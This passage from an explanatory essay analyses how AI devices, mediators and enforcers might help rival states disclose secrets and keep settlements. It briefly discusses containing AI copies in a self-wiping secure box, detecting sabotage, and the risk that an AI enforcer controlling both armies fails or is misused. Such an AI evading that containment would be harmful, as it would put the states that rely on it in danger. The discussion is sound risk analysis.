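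Economists often expect secrets like this to come out without any special procedure. The strongest states prove their strength, which makes the silent ones look weaker. The strongest of the silent states then have a reason to prove theirs, and so on. DiGiovanni and Clifton's example shows how this can fail when proving one fact exposes another.

The proposed solution is for each country to hand its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other country's device before acting. The second country's device reveals its army only if the first country's device is committed to making an acceptable offer and leaving the weak point alone. If it finds a different commitment, it reveals nothing and responds in the way that hurts the first country most.

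DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against that response. These include peaceful outcomes that waste nothing, some of which would be impossible if players could lie about their secrets. But the proof doesn't show that states would choose a peaceful outcome, because the devices can sustain wasteful ones too.

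The procedure would help in the earlier example of a receiver with a secret weapon. While the weapon stays secret, fighting is worth 50 to the receiver and 30 to the demander. If the demander commits in advance to give the receiver at least 50 after seeing proof of the weapon, the receiver can safely reveal it. Any share for the receiver between 50 and 70 leaves both sides at least as well off as a war would.

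Each device may wait for the other to commit. A device could avoid this by cooperating only with an exact match of an agreed design, but the two governments would then have to use identical software. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that simulate each other. Each program usually checks whether the other would disclose its secret and keep to the deal, and if so, does the same. With a small probability, it cooperates without checking, so that the simulations don't go on forever. A shared random signal makes the programs skip the check at the same moment.

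Cooperating without checking makes the programs slightly exploitable. If they do so 1 percent of the time, a cheat can gain at most this share of the largest possible payoff:

1 / 0.99² − 1 = 2 percent

The other conditions are much harder to meet. The disclosed facts must be impossible to fake, the commitments must be impossible to break, and each side must be able to see what the other's device will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton say no present human institution or AI system meets these conditions well enough. Letting a rival read a program might also reveal the secrets stored in it. To prevent this, they suggest putting copies of both sides' AI systems in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other and report only what the devices had decided. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

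A ban on lying requires only that a state's statements be true, while conditional disclosure also requires restricting what the other state does with the information. This would mean binding the other state's army as well as its negotiating program, because generals who had learned the location of a weak point could attack it whatever the program had promised. The procedure also works better for disclosing weapons than for disclosing resolve, since inspectors can't examine a government's willingness to fight.

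### What a neutral mediator can guarantee

A state may be more willing to tell its secrets to a mediator than to its rival. Forethought imagines an AI delegate for each side and a neutral AI mediator. The mediator would hear both sides in confidence, look for terms that both would accept, and propose them without revealing what it had heard. In the case of the secret weapon, it could recommend that the demander make the receiver a better offer, without explaining why. The demander might infer that the receiver was strong, but wouldn't learn how to counter the weapon.

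Fey and Ramsay show how much any such mediator could achieve if the two sides could still lie to it. Their method covers every procedure in which a state can reject a settlement and fight, however many rounds of talks it has. They replace each procedure with a simpler one in which the states report their secrets and the outcome follows automatically. If the states were acting in their own interests in the original procedure, neither gains by lying in the simpler one. So if no simple procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, none of the procedures the method covers can.

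When the only secret is each state's cost of fighting, a mediator can guarantee peace by dividing the prize according to the known odds of winning. In the worked example, each side would get 50, which is more than either could expect from war. Fey and Ramsay also prove that, if a state's cost of fighting might be as low as zero, every procedure that guarantees peace must give it the same average settlement whatever its true cost. The mediator would have to ignore what the states said about their costs, since otherwise states with high costs would claim to have low ones.

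Two states could therefore promise to divide every prize according to the odds and do without truthful AI. In the example, each would average 50, the same as if both were truthful. But a demander can make a final offer of 40 and keep 60, so it would be tempted to ignore the mediator as soon as a crisis began. The states would also have to agree on the odds, which is difficult when each has secrets about its strength.

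A mediator may be unable to guarantee peace when the receiver's strength is secret. In one type 1 crisis, for example, the receiver has a 60 percent chance of winning if it is strong and 40 percent if it is weak. The demander thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the receiver is weak, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 percent. To guarantee peace, the mediator must give every receiver what a strong one would accept, because a weak one can claim to be strong.

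| Cost of war to each side | A strong receiver needs | The demander needs | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 42 | 92 |
| 5 | 55 | 47 | 102 |

A mediator can guarantee peace if war costs each side 10, because the prize of 100 is then enough for both. If war costs each side 5, no mediation procedure can guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay point out that an outside power could make up the difference, which is only 2 in this case. When war costs little and the uncertainty is large, the subsidy could approach the value of the whole prize.

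A ban on lying to the mediator would remove this limit. With costs of 5, a strong receiver needs 55, and a demander that knows it faces a strong receiver needs 35. A weak receiver needs 35, and a demander that knows it faces a weak receiver needs 55. Each pair adds up to 90, so the mediator could always find peaceful terms if it knew whether the receiver was strong or weak. A mediator and a truthfulness agreement may therefore work better together than either does alone.

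Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, unless the mediator's designers give up many good deals. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps much, or in which a party has trouble telling when a lie would help. That might be enough for a business negotiation, but a state fighting over territory would put far more effort into finding lies that work, and could practice on a copy of the mediator if it obtained one.

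The mediator would also need to hold both states' secrets, whereas under a truthfulness agreement each state can keep its secrets to itself. Anyone who broke into the mediator could learn both countries' war plans. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today, and that the fullest version of its related idea, an AI arbitrator, would need more neutrality than anyone can yet achieve. It recommends starting with low-stakes uses. Two states might begin with fishing quotas, where a leak would be embarrassing but not disastrous.

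### Settlements that AI systems enforce

None of these arrangements makes a state keep its promises after the balance of power shifts. In the earlier example of a rising state, B can get 30 by fighting A now but expects nothing next year, because it can't trust A's promise to share.

A more ambitious proposal is for the rivals to build an AI system together and give it enough power to enforce their settlement, perhaps including control of their weapons. If the system would make A pay B 50 next year, B would no longer gain by attacking. A would also accept this, because a war now is worth only 30 to it. The system could also enforce disarmament promises, which governments have rarely dared to rely on. Supporters compare this to American states giving military power to a federal government.

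The enforcer would need to be far more trustworthy than a truthful negotiator, because a government can stop using a negotiator that fails and still have its army, while an enforcer that fails may control both armies. Each side would have to check that the other hadn't sabotaged the system while it was being built, and examining an AI model doesn't reliably show how it will behave years later. Supporters reply that states would not need certainty, only a better prospect than war, an argument that is strongest when war looks likely.

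Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that even very advanced AI probably won't let one nuclear power safely disarm another. If he is right, a state that is falling behind can still rely on its nuclear weapons and has little reason to hand them to a machine enforcer. If leaders believe he is wrong, they may want the enforcer more, but they may also attack before anyone has finished building it. The handover would also be dangerous, because a state that gave up its weapons a day early would be defenceless for that day.

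The enforcer could make both sides keep the settlement, but the terms would still depend on how strong each side was when they signed, so both would have reasons to exaggerate their strength during negotiations. Political leaders might also use the enforcer to secure their own positions permanently, at the expense of their citizens and of countries that had no part in the deal.

A smaller version would enforce payments without controlling the armies. Forethought describes AI arbitrators that could release money from escrow, where a third party holds it until the conditions of a deal are met. In the example, A could put 35 into escrow this year for B to collect next year if B hadn't attacked. B would prefer that to the 30 it could get by fighting, even if A later demanded the whole prize. The arrangement works only if the money is held where A can't seize it and B would accept money instead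 of what it is fighting for. A government that believes its survival is at stake might not accept any sum.
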